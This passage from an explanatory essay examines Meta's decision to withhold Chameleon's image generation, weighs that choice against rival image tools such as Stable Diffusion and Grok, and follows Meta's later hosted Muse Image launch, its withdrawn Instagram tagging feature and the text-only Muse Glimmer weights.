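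Meta could have reduced these drawbacks without publishing everything. It already collected contact details from everyone who downloaded the models, so it could have offered image output on its own servers to a smaller group of researchers whose identity and plans it had checked. This would have made more work for FAIR and excluded some people with good reasons to apply, but it would have let outsiders test the generated images while Meta could still cut off access.

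### Whether other image generators weakened the case

By June 2024, people who wanted to make fake pictures, for example to flood social media, already had better tools than Chameleon. In Discord conversations that AINews summarised that week, Stable Diffusion users compared the strengths of three generations of the model and recommended a faster variant for slow computers. SDXL, one of the models they praised, scores well above Chameleon 7B on GenEval. Chameleon was also slow, producing about 540 pictures a day on one A100 chip at the speed Meta's researchers measured before optimising the software.

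Unlike Stable Diffusion, Chameleon could write an article and illustrate it in one go, which might make it more convenient for producing fake news. But someone could get much the same result by using one model for the text and another for the pictures, and the pictures would probably look better.

There is still a case for Meta's caution. If every developer justifies a release by pointing to tools that already exist, nobody has a reason to hold anything back, and the number of tools keeps growing. A company is also responsible for its own products, whatever others have published. And the existence of similar tools justifies a release only if the new model has no unusual weaknesses. Meta knew more about Chameleon's pictures than anyone outside the company and may have seen problems it didn't describe.

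While Meta withheld Chameleon's image output, other developers released image tools. In August 2024, The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that the chatbot Grok had a new image tool without most of the usual guardrails, and that offensive pictures of politicians and celebrities had flooded X. Only paying X subscribers could use the tool, so its developer could have blocked such requests on its own servers. Harmful pictures can therefore also come from models without public weights if the company that controls access doesn't block them.

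Withholding Chameleon's image output probably prevented little harm, because the model was worse than what was freely available and the restriction didn't last. A more plausible justification is that Meta had not made the images safe enough to release under its own name. That would be a respectable reason, but Meta did not give it.

### Meta's later choices

Meta appears never to have released Chameleon's image output. A March 2025 copy of the model card still listed more details and usage examples as "coming soon", although people had downloaded the 7B version almost 27,000 times in the previous month. The code repository went more than a year without a change. In December 2025, Hugging Face's documentation still described the image module as not yet released.

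In its next prominent release of an image generator, in July 2026, Meta kept the model on its own servers. The Next Web's *Meta debuts Muse Image, its first AI image model* reports that Meta launched Muse Image in its Meta AI chatbot and planned to add it to Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division led by Alexandr Wang, developed the model. Meta told Axios, for *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. The marketing blog Metricool reports in *Meta Launches Muse Image* that the tool also puts an invisible watermark on every picture. Because Meta hosts the model, it can apply such measures to every request.

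A Muse Image feature that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person into a picture immediately drew objections. Axios reported that the people tagged received no notification and had to opt out if they objected. The consumer group Public Citizen called this an invasion of privacy, the talent agency CAA demanded that Meta ask for consent first, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out.

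Meta launched Muse Image on a Tuesday and withdrew its Instagram tagging tool that Friday, 10 July, Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The rest of the model stayed available. Users could still add people from photographs they had uploaded themselves, according to PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool, preps Muse Image for advertisers*.

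Meta could not have withdrawn a feature this way from weights that users had downloaded. But hosting the model did not make the original decision any wiser. Critics objected to a feature Meta had designed and switched on by default, not to a failure of the model's filters. Meta also could not delete pictures that users had already saved.

A month later, Meta released weights again. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30B model that accepts text, images and video and can run on a user's own hardware. It does not return images. NVIDIA describes its output as text, and Meta's *Muse Glimmer* page lists it as a model that turns images and text into text. When a user asks it to find a bridge in a photograph, it gives the bridge's position as text.

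Muse Glimmer also outputs only text, but unlike with Chameleon, Meta had no image output to disable. The model consists of an image encoder with 2 billion parameters and a text decoder with 28 billion, and neither generates images. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use and doesn't ban users from enabling disabled functions. The developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed this in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* as an improvement on the old Llama licences.
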